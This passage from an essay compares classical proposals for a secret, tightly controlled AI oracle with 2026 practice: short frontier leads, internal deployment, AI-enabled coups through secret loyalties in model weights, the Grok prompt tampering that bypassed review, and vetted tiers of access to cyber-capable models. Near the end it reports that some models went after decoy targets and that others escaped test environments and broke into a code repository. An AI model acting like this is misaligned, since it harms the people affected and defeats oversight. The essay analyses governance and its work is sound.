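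In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom uses "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code and publishing algorithms and scientific ideas promptly. He expects this to do good in the short term, since more people can use what already exists, but he worries about the last stage before superintelligence. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers will differ only in their computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front.

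Bostrom imagines a project that finishes its AI and then needs six more months to design, install and test the controls. If a less careful rival is a few weeks behind, the project loses its lead by doing this work. It would also lose its lead by using safeguards that slow the system down, for example if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. A project with a long lead could accept the slowdown for a while.

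The risk also grows with the number of competitors. Suppose each developer near the front has an independent 10 per cent chance of going ahead without adequate safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is 27 per cent with three developers and 65 per cent with ten. These figures are only illustrative, but this step in the argument is the hardest to avoid, because the careful developers cannot make a careless one stop.

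Bostrom also gives several good arguments for openness. Outsiders can correct the group-think of a closed team, and this may help safety more than performance, because a team can more easily fool itself about whether its system is safe than about whether it works. Competitors who expect to share the benefits have less reason to hurry. Openness makes it less likely that one small group will control the future. Secrecy would also make recruiting harder, since talented researchers like to publish.

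One of his arguments raises a problem for the small secret team. If every developer keeps its work secret, each has to make every discovery itself, and a group twice as large has more than twice the chance of winning. A small group does better when everyone else publishes, because it can use their ideas and add the last one. The secret team in the classical proposals therefore depends on other researchers publishing while it keeps its own work secret. That may have seemed a natural assumption in 2012, when most AI research was public, but it would become less true as other developers also became secretive.

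Bostrom regards openness about safety techniques as clearly good, and openness about a project's goals and governance as generally welcome. He suggests that a project might share its science and code at first and stop when the race becomes critical. He recognizes that a promise to share means little if the project can withdraw it as soon as sharing matters. OpenAI has since followed roughly this course, starting out open, and no longer publishes how its strongest models work.

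His definition covers code and ideas, but not the right to ask a finished system questions. A company can be almost entirely closed in this sense and still sell answers to a billion people. The classical authors had no reason to separate the two, because the project they imagined kept everything to itself.

### How long a lead lasts now

The case for secrecy assumes that one project is clearly ahead and will stay ahead long enough to use its lead. Recent years don't fit that assumption. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the lead among AI models changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median leader kept it for about seven weeks. In 2026, open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can run, trailed the best closed models by about four months.

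Bostrom's careful project needs six more months to install its controls. At the 2026 rate, its closest rivals would pass it within weeks, and the best open-weight models would pass it before the six months were over. Secrecy has not given the leading project nearly enough time for such a pause.

In a reply to Bostrom that Grace published with her notes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a small group with a new technology usually sells or leases it to society at large, though war can be an exception, because a technology is more useful the more widely people use it. He thought a project with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, a later post from AI Impacts, responds to the similar objection that progress will resemble the Industrial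 Revolution, spread among many factions that trade with and steal from one another, and that coalitions will form against any frontrunner.

Grace adds that an AI can be enormously capable without giving anybody a strategic advantage, because different people may control its many copies. This fairly describes a public assistant such as ChatGPT, which does a great deal of work in total, but does it for more than a billion users who want different things, without following a single strategy.

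Still, the short leads of 2026 are consistent with the classical argument. In Bostrom's model, a lead of seven weeks or four months gives little advantage at the crossover and becomes overwhelming only near the end of takeoff. If takeoff had not begun, the model would also lead us to expect the leading project to change often. Whether AI systems have started to speed up their own development therefore matters more than how short the current leads are.

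Anthropic reported that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. At Bostrom's crossover, the effort going into the system is twice what people alone provide, so the lack of a doubling suggests that the crossover had not happened by the autumn of 2026. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic's measure of pace is not the same as the quantity in Bostrom's equation. The share of work that Claude leads was also rising too fast to assume that the crossover is far away.

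The count of leaders includes only models that people outside the company have been able to test, so it would also leave out a developer that had something much better and told nobody.

### Who pays for a secret

Christiano's billion-dollar project now looks small. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at between $720 billion and $740 billion. The four companies spent over $210 billion of that in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The total includes data centres for ordinary cloud customers, so it overstates what any one model costs, but it indicates the scale on which the leading systems now operate.

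Spending on this scale is difficult to hide. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) calculates from company filings that five firms, the same four and Oracle, spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in one quarter. Bostrom's untraceable project, small and secret from the outset, would have to do without most of this equipment. A few people with modest computers might still succeed if the last step towards superintelligence is a single clever idea, but nothing in the large companies' spending suggests that they expect this.

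It is also difficult to finance without customers. PYMNTS reports that the five firms spent $31.8 billion more in the quarter than their operations generated, and that only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the *Financial Times*, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow (the money from operations left after investment) of minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year before. Investors are already uneasy, and 52 per cent of fund managers surveyed in November expected at least one of the largest spenders to announce a cut within six months.

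A company in this position can't keep its best product in a sealed room for long, because it needs sales to persuade investors to keep funding it. A government could, since it can raise taxes and doesn't report quarterly earnings. Danaher's assumption of wealthy backers, perhaps governments, was therefore more important than it appeared in 2014. Most of the old case for secrecy applies again if the sponsor is a state at war or afraid of one, as with the Manhattan Project.

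The commercial pressure applies to computing time as well as cash. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Microsoft's finance chief told analysts the company still had "demand that exceeds supply". During such a shortage, a developer can't sell the computing time it uses on a model for its own staff.

High spending also makes a decisive lead easier in one respect. Christiano's jump was 10,000-fold because his project started with only a billion dollars. That jump is equivalent to $10 trillion, which a company investing $220 billion a year, as Amazon plans to, could match with about a 45-fold improvement. But three other companies are investing from over half as much to almost as much, and all of them would have to fall behind at the same time.

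### What companies still keep to themselves

Companies that sell an AI system's answers can't hide that the system exists, and they advertise what it can do, but they keep secret how they made it. China similarly sold silk abroad for more than two thousand years while punishing with death anyone who revealed how to make it, and the Romans never learned the technique. A chatbot's answers reveal more than silk did, because competitors can study them and train their own models on them. Employees also change jobs and take ideas with them. Leads have been short, which suggests that methods spread quickly or that several groups find them at about the same time.

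The most valuable secret is probably the weights, the trained parameters of a finished model. Bostrom argued that a rival closely watching the leading project might still need months to switch to its approach. A participant in the discussion of Grace's notes asked why the rival couldn't simply run the leader's code. Another replied that the code might suit different hardware, or that the rival might take a while to conclude that its own technology wouldn't overtake the leader's. The question is a good one for a modern model, because a thief with the weights and enough hardware could skip the cost of training and run the model without the classifiers that screen its answers. The weights need the protection that the classical authors wanted for the oracle itself, and a developer can guard them without turning away any customers.

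When a company uses an unreleased model for its own work, a practice called internal deployment, it brings back much of the classical arrangement. The people who ask the questions work for the organisation that controls the model, and outsiders know only what the company tells them. OpenAI's decision not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra kept the model from customers, but it did not by itself determine whether staff could keep using it.

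In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released, so the public could read the model's answers but couldn't ask it anything. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can verify, so mathematicians could check those results without access to the model, a role close to the one the 2012 paper gave to independent experts. OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. Mathematics is unusually well suited to this kind of release. A company that used a private model to find weaknesses in software, or to design its next model, would have much less reason to publish what it learned.

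Whether a company sells a model or keeps it depends on which is worth more. Grace doubted that successful projects would treat this as a strategic decision, because one option would be obviously better in the circumstances. Her example was the invention of writing, which a lone inventor would have been foolish to keep secret in a bid for power. For most of the period since 2022, selling has been the obvious choice. Keeping the model becomes more attractive as it does more of its developer's research, because the company then gives up some of its own progress with every hour of computing time it sells. A share of twenty-six per cent, under human supervision, is probably not enough to make keeping it the better choice. At some higher share, a company acting sensibly could begin to keep its best model for itself, even if it also had a better reason to delay the release, such as giving defenders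 time to repair their software.

One project could pull ahead without anyone outside noticing. Its customers would still be using an older model, which might itself be improving every few weeks, and published rankings would show the competing projects close together. Neither the older model nor the rankings would reveal how much progress the staff had made on a newer, unreleased model.

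## The small team as a danger in its own right

Keeping an oracle secret hides it from rivals and thieves, but also from anyone who might object to how the staff use it. The classical authors knew that the staff could be a problem. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom call people "error-prone, power-hungry, and vulnerable to social manipulation" and warn about the social consequences if only a small group knows the oracle's answers.

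Suppose the oracle has confirmed that the migraine drug disturbs the heart's rhythm. Until the staff tell the regulator, that knowledge is worth a lot of money. One of them could bet against the manufacturer's shares, or take money from the manufacturer to keep quiet. The oracle would still be in its box and its answer would be true, so none of the safeguards against it would have failed.

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that an oracle that works exactly as intended is still a source of immense power, which its operator might use for her own ends. *Superintelligence 15* notes from the same chapter that ranking the castes by safety is harder than it looks, partly because some of them may depend on a single human. Whoever asks an oracle questions decides what to do with the answers, whereas a sovereign whose builders had given it good goals wouldn't obey a corrupt owner. So an oracle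 may not be the safest caste, even though it does the least.

The writer Clay Farris Naff, a participant in that discussion, imagined a narcissistic, aggressive man in charge of the oracle, and suggested Henry VIII, Stalin and Kim Jong-un as guides to what would follow. He thought such people were far from rare and that institutions normally hold them back. He saw this as an argument against the seemingly safe oracle and for a machine with enough autonomy to refuse a genocidal command, which Armstrong's oracle cannot do.

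### Trusted by whom

Whether the operators deserved to be called "trusted" depends on who has to trust them. Bostrom's background checks serve the sponsor, so a dictator could use them to pick a team that he could trust but that his subjects had good reason to fear. The checks also look for the wrong traits from the subjects' point of view, since a technician can keep secrets and resist flattery and still want to run the country.

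The classical texts give outsiders very little reason to trust the team. The main exceptions are the 2012 proposals to publish the questions and put them to a vote requiring a nine-tenths majority.

OpenAI's founders are probably the closest real case to the team that the classical authors imagined. They meant to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), they chose one another, and they had thought about the dangers. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), the company's reply to Musk's lawsuit, reproduces some of their early emails. In November 2015 Altman suggested a five-person board made up of himself, Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and two outsiders whom the three of them would choose. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released a technology that might endanger humanity.

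In 2017 OpenAI's founders were planning a for-profit company. Musk wanted the right to appoint four directors, while Sutskever, Altman and Greg Brockman would have three between them. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly. If the board grew to sixteen, he would have a quarter of the votes.

However, Musk's terms also said that a new director needed the consent of all but one of the existing directors. On a board of seven, two refusals would keep a newcomer out, so his four directors could have kept the board at seven and held their majority for as long as he liked. A near-unanimity rule preserves the status quo, which can stop a project from asking the oracle a reckless question but can also keep one person in control.

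On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the proposed company structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They shared his worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship", and thought it was a bad idea to build a company that would let Musk do the same. They also had doubts about Altman, because his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed. They blamed themselves for letting the prospect of money stop them from raising the question of control, and Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough.

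OpenAI chose which emails to publish while defending itself against Musk, so the selection probably favours the other founders. Even so, the founders admired one another and ran an organisation of about 55 employees that was nowhere near AGI. If they couldn't agree on whom to trust with AGI, a sponsor's assurance that its team is trustworthy is weak evidence.

### Many AIs instead of one

OpenAI's public answer to concentrated power was to spread AI widely, a commitment that appears in two versions of its founding statement of 11 December 2015. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), which reposted the statement that day, has the call for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later. The copy on OpenAI's website, *Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015), has the same date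 but ends at "as possible", without "safely".

The word "safely" could have been dropped very early. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quoted the sentence without it on 17 December, though he may have shortened it himself. The word matters because it leaves room for a gatekeeper, who has to decide what is safe to distribute. Without it, the sentence doesn't mention any such decision.

*Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) quotes an interview with OpenAI's founders in which the journalist Steven Levy asked whether OpenAI would be helping a "Dr. Evil" who used its work. Altman answered that most people are good and can together contain the bad ones, and he thought a great many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He considered it much more dangerous for a single AI to be a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went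 wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

This argument works only if the AIs are roughly equal in strength and defenders have time to respond. The second condition is more plausible for some harms than others. If a company uses AI to fix prices, its competitors and customers can use AI to expose it, and the damage can be undone. If somebody releases a virus, a million well-meaning AIs can help make a vaccine, but people will die before it is ready. Broad access is therefore a better remedy for the abuse of power than for the kinds of misuse that worried Bostrom in *Information Hazards*.

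Alexander replied that wide distribution also spreads dangerous capability. He imagines scientists in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they invent a bomb that anybody can make out of car parts and post the instructions to every household. If the builder makes a mistake, the bomb blows up half the world. This breaks the monopoly, but everyone is dead within a week.

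Alexander shared Bostrom's worry about careless rivals in AI. If a "Dr. Good" publishes everything she learns, a "Dr. Amoral" can skip the testing, and the most careless person sets the pace. Alexander said this depends on a sudden takeoff and on machines that are hard to control. If AI improves slowly and follows instructions, he thought, the main worry is who controls it, and OpenAI's approach makes the most sense.

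Sutskever accepted much of this reasoning in private. In an email to Musk quoted by VentureBeat, he wrote that if takeoff is sudden and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help "someone unscrupulous" with a great deal of hardware. He told Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal, and that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. Musk replied "Yup". *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) published this exchange. Although the founders had first promised to share their research, it cited the free version of ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using every day, as evidence of broad access.

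### Three routes to a coup

Alexander was not very worried about a small group with too much power. He expected governments to act against anybody who became a quarter as powerful as they were, and he thought rule by Google's founder would be much less bad than extinction. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take the danger more seriously in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought.

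Their argument starts from the fact that nobody has ever been able to seize a country alone. A coup needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep the offices running, and it fails if enough of them refuse. AI systems that can do their work would remove this obstacle, so a very small group, or even one person, might succeed in an established democracy. Sutskever and Brockman had made a similar point to Musk. He had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power, and they disagreed because once a company was on track to AGI, it would matter much more than any individual.

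Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which this could happen. Public sale affects each of them differently:

| Route | What the group needs | Effect of selling the system widely |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive access to superhuman skills in fields such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking | A system much stronger than anyone else's | Weakens the group, if customers get the same system as the staff |
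| Secret loyalty, built into a system that passes its tests and later acts for the people who made it | Other people who rely on that system | Strengthens the group, because more institutions come to rely on it |
| Open loyalty, where a leader replaces soldiers or officials with AI that obeys only him | Authority over an army or a government | Makes little difference, because he already gives the orders |

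In the classical oracle project, a few people question the only superintelligence, and everyone else has no access to one. Selling the system narrows the gap between the two groups but doesn't close it. A company can keep a newer model for its own use, and it can use the customers' model without its safeguards. It could also run the model on an entire data centre, while a subscriber buys only a few hours of its work.

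Secret loyalty is the danger that selling the machine to the public makes worse. Whoever plants a hidden allegiance in a machine used by ten people can mislead only those ten, but can influence armies, ministries and newspapers if they all use it.

The argument is open to good objections. It applies to AI more broadly capable than people, and no army could run on the assistants of 2026. Recent leads have lasted a few weeks, which leaves little time to exploit exclusive access. An insider planting a secret loyalty would have to hide it from colleagues, and it would have to survive later training. Alexander's objection that the government would step in is weaker, because Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar count heads of government among the people who might attempt a coup.

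### The Grok incident

In May 2025 one employee changed what Grok, a widely used chatbot, said about politics. Grok belongs to Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and answers questions on his social network, X. On 14 May it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including some about baseball and video games, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). When the computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent it a photograph she had taken at a dog show and asked, "is this true?", it replied with a passage about attacks on white farmers. Musk had often made similar claims, which the South African government strongly denies.

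xAI explained itself nearly two days later. At about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time, an employee had altered Grok's prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with each user's question. The new text directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said that this broke its policies and that somebody had "circumvented" the review that such changes go through, a word quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company didn't say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The account is xAI's own, and it leaves open who made the change and why.

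It was also the second such case in about three months. In February, somebody had instructed Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anybody and who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

Both before and after the change, Grok's users could ask what they liked and ignore the answers, but they had no control over the instructions. Power is divided this way in any public assistant, so selling answers to millions of people doesn't by itself disperse the power that the classical authors worried about. Golbeck observed that the people in charge of these systems can very easily manipulate the version of the truth the systems give.

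Public access did help in one way, because the thousands of strangers using Grok noticed the fault within a day. If a member of a sealed project had tampered with the oracle, no outside users would have been there to notice.

People noticed only because the change was clumsy. Golbeck thought that somebody had meant Grok to give its scripted answer less often and had made a mistake. The answer would have looked like an opinion had it appeared only when people asked about South Africa. If a hidden instruction slants one answer in a hundred, an outsider who asks 300 test questions has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one slanted answer. If it affects one user in a million, she would need to pose as about three million different users to have the same chance, and she would still have to recognise the slant. Among ChatGPT's weekly users, such an instruction would still reach more than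 twice as many people as there are members of the United States Congress.

It is uncertain how much such slanting could achieve. The effects Hackenburg and colleagues measured mostly wore off, but someone who controlled a popular assistant could repeat the message every day.

xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review and to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. These are sensible reforms, and few AI companies had gone so far. They deal best with an employee who acts alone. An owner who wants a different answer can order the reviewers to approve it. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI went on to reverse prompt changes after Grok gave racist responses, so a published prompt can still be a bad one.

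Publishing prompts also reveals only the part of the system written in English. OpenAI made GPT-4o flatter its users by changing its training rewards, and nobody could have learned that from its prompt. A loyalty of the kind that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe could be in the weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can simply read. Finding it would require access to the model and to the records of who trained it and on what.

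### Outsiders inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something close to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted AI companies to accept outside evaluators embedded among their staff, and he committed Anthropic to doing so even if others did not. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). Musk posted "Dario is right" but made no commitment for xAI in that post.

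Amodei's essay was mainly about the speed of AI development, but embedded evaluators could also help prevent abuse by insiders. They might know about a powerful model that the company had never announced, which would make exclusive access harder to hide. They could also check that no one can change a prompt alone. This depends on what the company lets them see and whom they may tell. For example, an evaluator who finds a secret loyalty in a model but can report it only to the chief executive can't help if the chief executive put it there.

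On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

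Ordinary corporate controls would have addressed the Grok incident fairly directly, since xAI had a review process and an employee bypassed it. The board committee is a weaker safeguard because its independence depends on who appoints the directors. Under the terms Musk proposed to OpenAI in 2017, he would have chosen most of them. An external auditor can be more independent, but the company normally pays the auditor, and someone trained to look for missing money may not know how to look for a hidden instruction.

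Trump said at the signing that he would name somebody to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". If Clayton's office takes on the accord, it could constrain company executives, since an intelligence agency has investigators and access to secrets that no auditor can match. But Clayton works for the president, so his office would be a poor check on a president who wanted an AI workforce loyal only to himself. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments set rules for their own use of advanced AI and buy the systems they depend on from several independent suppliers. Such a government would at least have to corrupt several companies at once, and an official who noticed one system behaving strangely could compare it with another.

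## Vetted access to the strongest models in 2026

Auditors and embedded evaluators would check what a company's own staff do with its models. During 2026 the large developers also began to check some of their customers. They went back to choosing who could use a few of their strongest models, as a classical oracle project would have done.

### From a guest list to an application form

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available, because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected such abilities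 to spread soon to people who would use them less carefully, and it wanted important software repaired first. It therefore chose who would get the model: eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain such software.

Mythos Preview was closer to the classical oracle than any public assistant, since Anthropic withheld the whole model from the public and picked its users by name. But it already had far more users than a project team would. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for roughly 150 more organisations in June. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) said that some of them ran power, water, healthcare and communications services, and that the *Financial Times* had reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity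 agency also had access. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quoted Anthropic's estimate that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic meant to offer models this strong to everyone once it could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. On 9 June it released its next model in two versions. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had classifiers for risky fields. Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards lifted, went only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic admits in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that it set Fable's safeguards cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, though on average they triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

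Then the US government intervened, Mythos 5 became unavailable, and Anthropic apologised to its customers. It later restored access for a set of US organisations, after the government approved this and lifted export controls on the model, according to the announcements listed on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. The next pair of models came out on 1 September, and eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that Mythos 5.1 was limited to certain US organisations, although the partners added in June came from more than fifteen countries. The classical authors expected governments to sponsor a project, spy on it or take it over, but gave little thought to a government that leaves the model with its developer and decides which customers may use it.

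On 6 October Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had relaxed the safeguards on weaker models for vetted security teams. The merged programme has three tiers, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms. (A red team attacks an organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.)

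| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and writing exploits | Organisations only | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations only, reviewed with the US government | 25 | None |

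Members of Project Glasswing moved into the top tier. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the restricted and public versions at the same price, $8 per million input tokens. Mythos Preview had cost $25, so in seven months the restricted model became about two-thirds cheaper, and organisations could apply for it instead of waiting for an invitation.

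### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February. By April it covered "thousands of verified individual defenders" and hundreds of teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*. OpenAI's current programme, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Blue is for defenders, and Red is for customers who carry out authorised attacks.

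On 1 September OpenAI said that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its rules on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a group of testers would get access to advanced cybersecurity work first, and defenders would get it later through Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced functions. The version of Astra on general sale refuses advanced cyber requests.

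Refusals don't always work. In tests that tried to trick the models into breaking their rules, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited cyber requests, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. About one request in twelve still got through. Someone who tried ten times with the same odds each time would have about a 59 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915^10). The true figure could be well below that, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI can close an account after the first few. But the calculation shows why a company might not want to depend on refusals alone for its most dangerous functions.

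In November OpenAI added a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, and released it first to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI says it outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Anthropic sells the public the same model that vetted customers get, with more safeguards, whereas OpenAI also withholds a more skilled model.

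Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and restricted access to it at first.

### One capability at a time

In classical oracle proposals, access was a single permission, so anyone allowed to question the oracle could ask about chemistry, computer security or politics. In 2026 developers grant permission field by field. Approval for Anthropic's cyber programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so a vetted security engineer who asks about biological viruses meets the same blocks as everyone else. VKTR, a trade site, reported in June that Anthropic planned to give some biomedical researchers a model with its biology and chemistry safeguards removed but its cyber safeguards still on. Anthropic now runs a separate programme for life scientists.

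This is roughly how the capability condition would have to work for a machine whose abilities develop unevenly. It also means the public loses less. When Fable 5.2 blocks a cyber request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. For most scientific work, a customer without special access has practically the same model. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent on a benchmark of scientific work and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

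For attacks on computer systems the difference is enormous. Anthropic ran Opus 5.5 on ten challenges that require a model to plan and carry out an attack in several stages, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results for three settings:

- With no special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt.
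- With Defense Access, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded.
- With Red Team Access, they blocked nothing, and the model completed 34 attempts.

The 34 successes out of 50 under Red Team Access come to 68 per cent, almost the same as the 67.6 per cent that Opus 5.5 scored on this benchmark with its safeguards off. On this test, Red Team Access amounts to removing the safeguards. The four successes under Defense Access could mean that the blocks at that tier miss some attacks, or that some of the challenges resemble work that defenders are allowed to do.

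Permitted and forbidden work are hard to tell apart because attack and defence both begin with finding a flaw. Anthropic lets the public use its models to look for flaws in source code they own, but it can't easily tell from the code who owns it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on its public models as "conservative" and says they block most cyber work. Fable 5.2 has since eased these restrictions, blocking about 60 per cent fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic says it is just as safe.

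### Vetted users and classical operators

Anthropic mostly checks whether an applicant is a real person with a real job, whereas Armstrong looked for the least corruptible gatekeeper. An individual must show a government photo ID and describe her security work, and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm can cite an industry accreditation or a flaw it was recently publicly credited with finding. The two upper tiers require background checks like those Bostrom described, but the organisation runs them itself and attests to Anthropic that it has done so. Applicants do not have to show that they would resist a persuasive AI. Rejected applicants may reapply after seven days.

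The groups are also much larger than a classical team. About 200 organisations had joined Project Glasswing by June. If all of them moved to the top tier and each used its 25 places, 5,000 people would be in that tier, which is the smallest and least restricted. Suppose each of them had a 0.1 per cent chance of misusing the model or letting someone else use it. By the formula for leaks, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or more than 99 per cent, so a developer cannot rely on choosing people well at that scale.

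Stolen accounts add to the risk because a thief gets the same access as the approved user. Anthropic therefore requires multi-factor authentication, and every tier must replace its API keys (the passwords that let software reach a model) at least every seven days. VKTR ran a headline about an unauthorised group that had reportedly reached Anthropic's "most dangerous AI" days after launch. A headline alone is weak evidence, but the requirements suggest that Anthropic takes the possibility of unauthorised access seriously.

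Vetted users can ask questions much more freely than the operators in classical proposals could. The 2012 rules called for a few narrow questions, perhaps published in advance. Anthropic's terms allow almost any security work within a tier and list the forbidden uses, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

Two of Anthropic's arrangements do look classical. A security firm needs separate approval to use the model for clients. Under the "managed service" version, clients receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, and never prompt the model or see its raw output. In effect the firm's staff are the operators, and the client is like the patient who hears about the migraine drug from her doctor.

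The other arrangement is Claude Security, which scans a company's code. Claude Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through it even if they are outside the verification programme, according to Help Net Security. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* explains that when Anthropic put Mythos 5 into such tools in August, users could get only certain outputs, such as a flaw or a patch, and the model would reject a request to carry out an attack. Armstrong wanted to limit the form of an oracle's replies to leave less room for a hidden message, whereas Anthropic limits it because a patch is less useful to an attacker than an exploit. With the output restricted, Anthropic doesn't need to vet every customer who sees it.

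In the classical project the staff watched the machine, but developers now watch their customers as well. Anthropic normally requires customers of its Mythos models to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days so that it can look for misuse, and by default people review what the automatic monitoring flags. OpenAI has made GPT-6 Cyber check in with the company more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. Some organisations that already had an agreement under which Anthropic stores nothing can keep that agreement. They presumably have very confidential data, which makes the exemption understandable, but misuse by one of them would be harder to detect. Anthropic is preparing a system that would run the monitoring on data stored on the customer's own infrastructure.

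The purpose of the restriction has changed most. Classical projects limited access partly to protect the operators from the machine and partly to keep answers and capabilities inside the project. Anthropic and OpenAI want to keep attack skills away from people who would misuse them and let defenders use them first. They also want to sell these skills, and Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales for defensive security as a critical source of revenue.

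The developers also worry about what the models might do by themselves, but they deal with that mainly through measures other than vetted access. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its isolation and monitoring. It then tested whether Astra would try to enter forbidden systems when its task was difficult. Astra stayed within its task, but GPT-5.6 Sol, run without the safeguards used in its products, went after decoy targets in 56 per cent of comparable tests.

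Vetting customers would not have prevented the worst incidents of this kind in 2026. Over the summer, models from OpenAI's 5.6 series escaped from internal test environments and broke into part of a major online repository of AI code. OpenAI was running the tests itself, so there was no outside customer to vet. Training for GPT-6 Cyber included a simulation of that incident.

### How long the head start lasts

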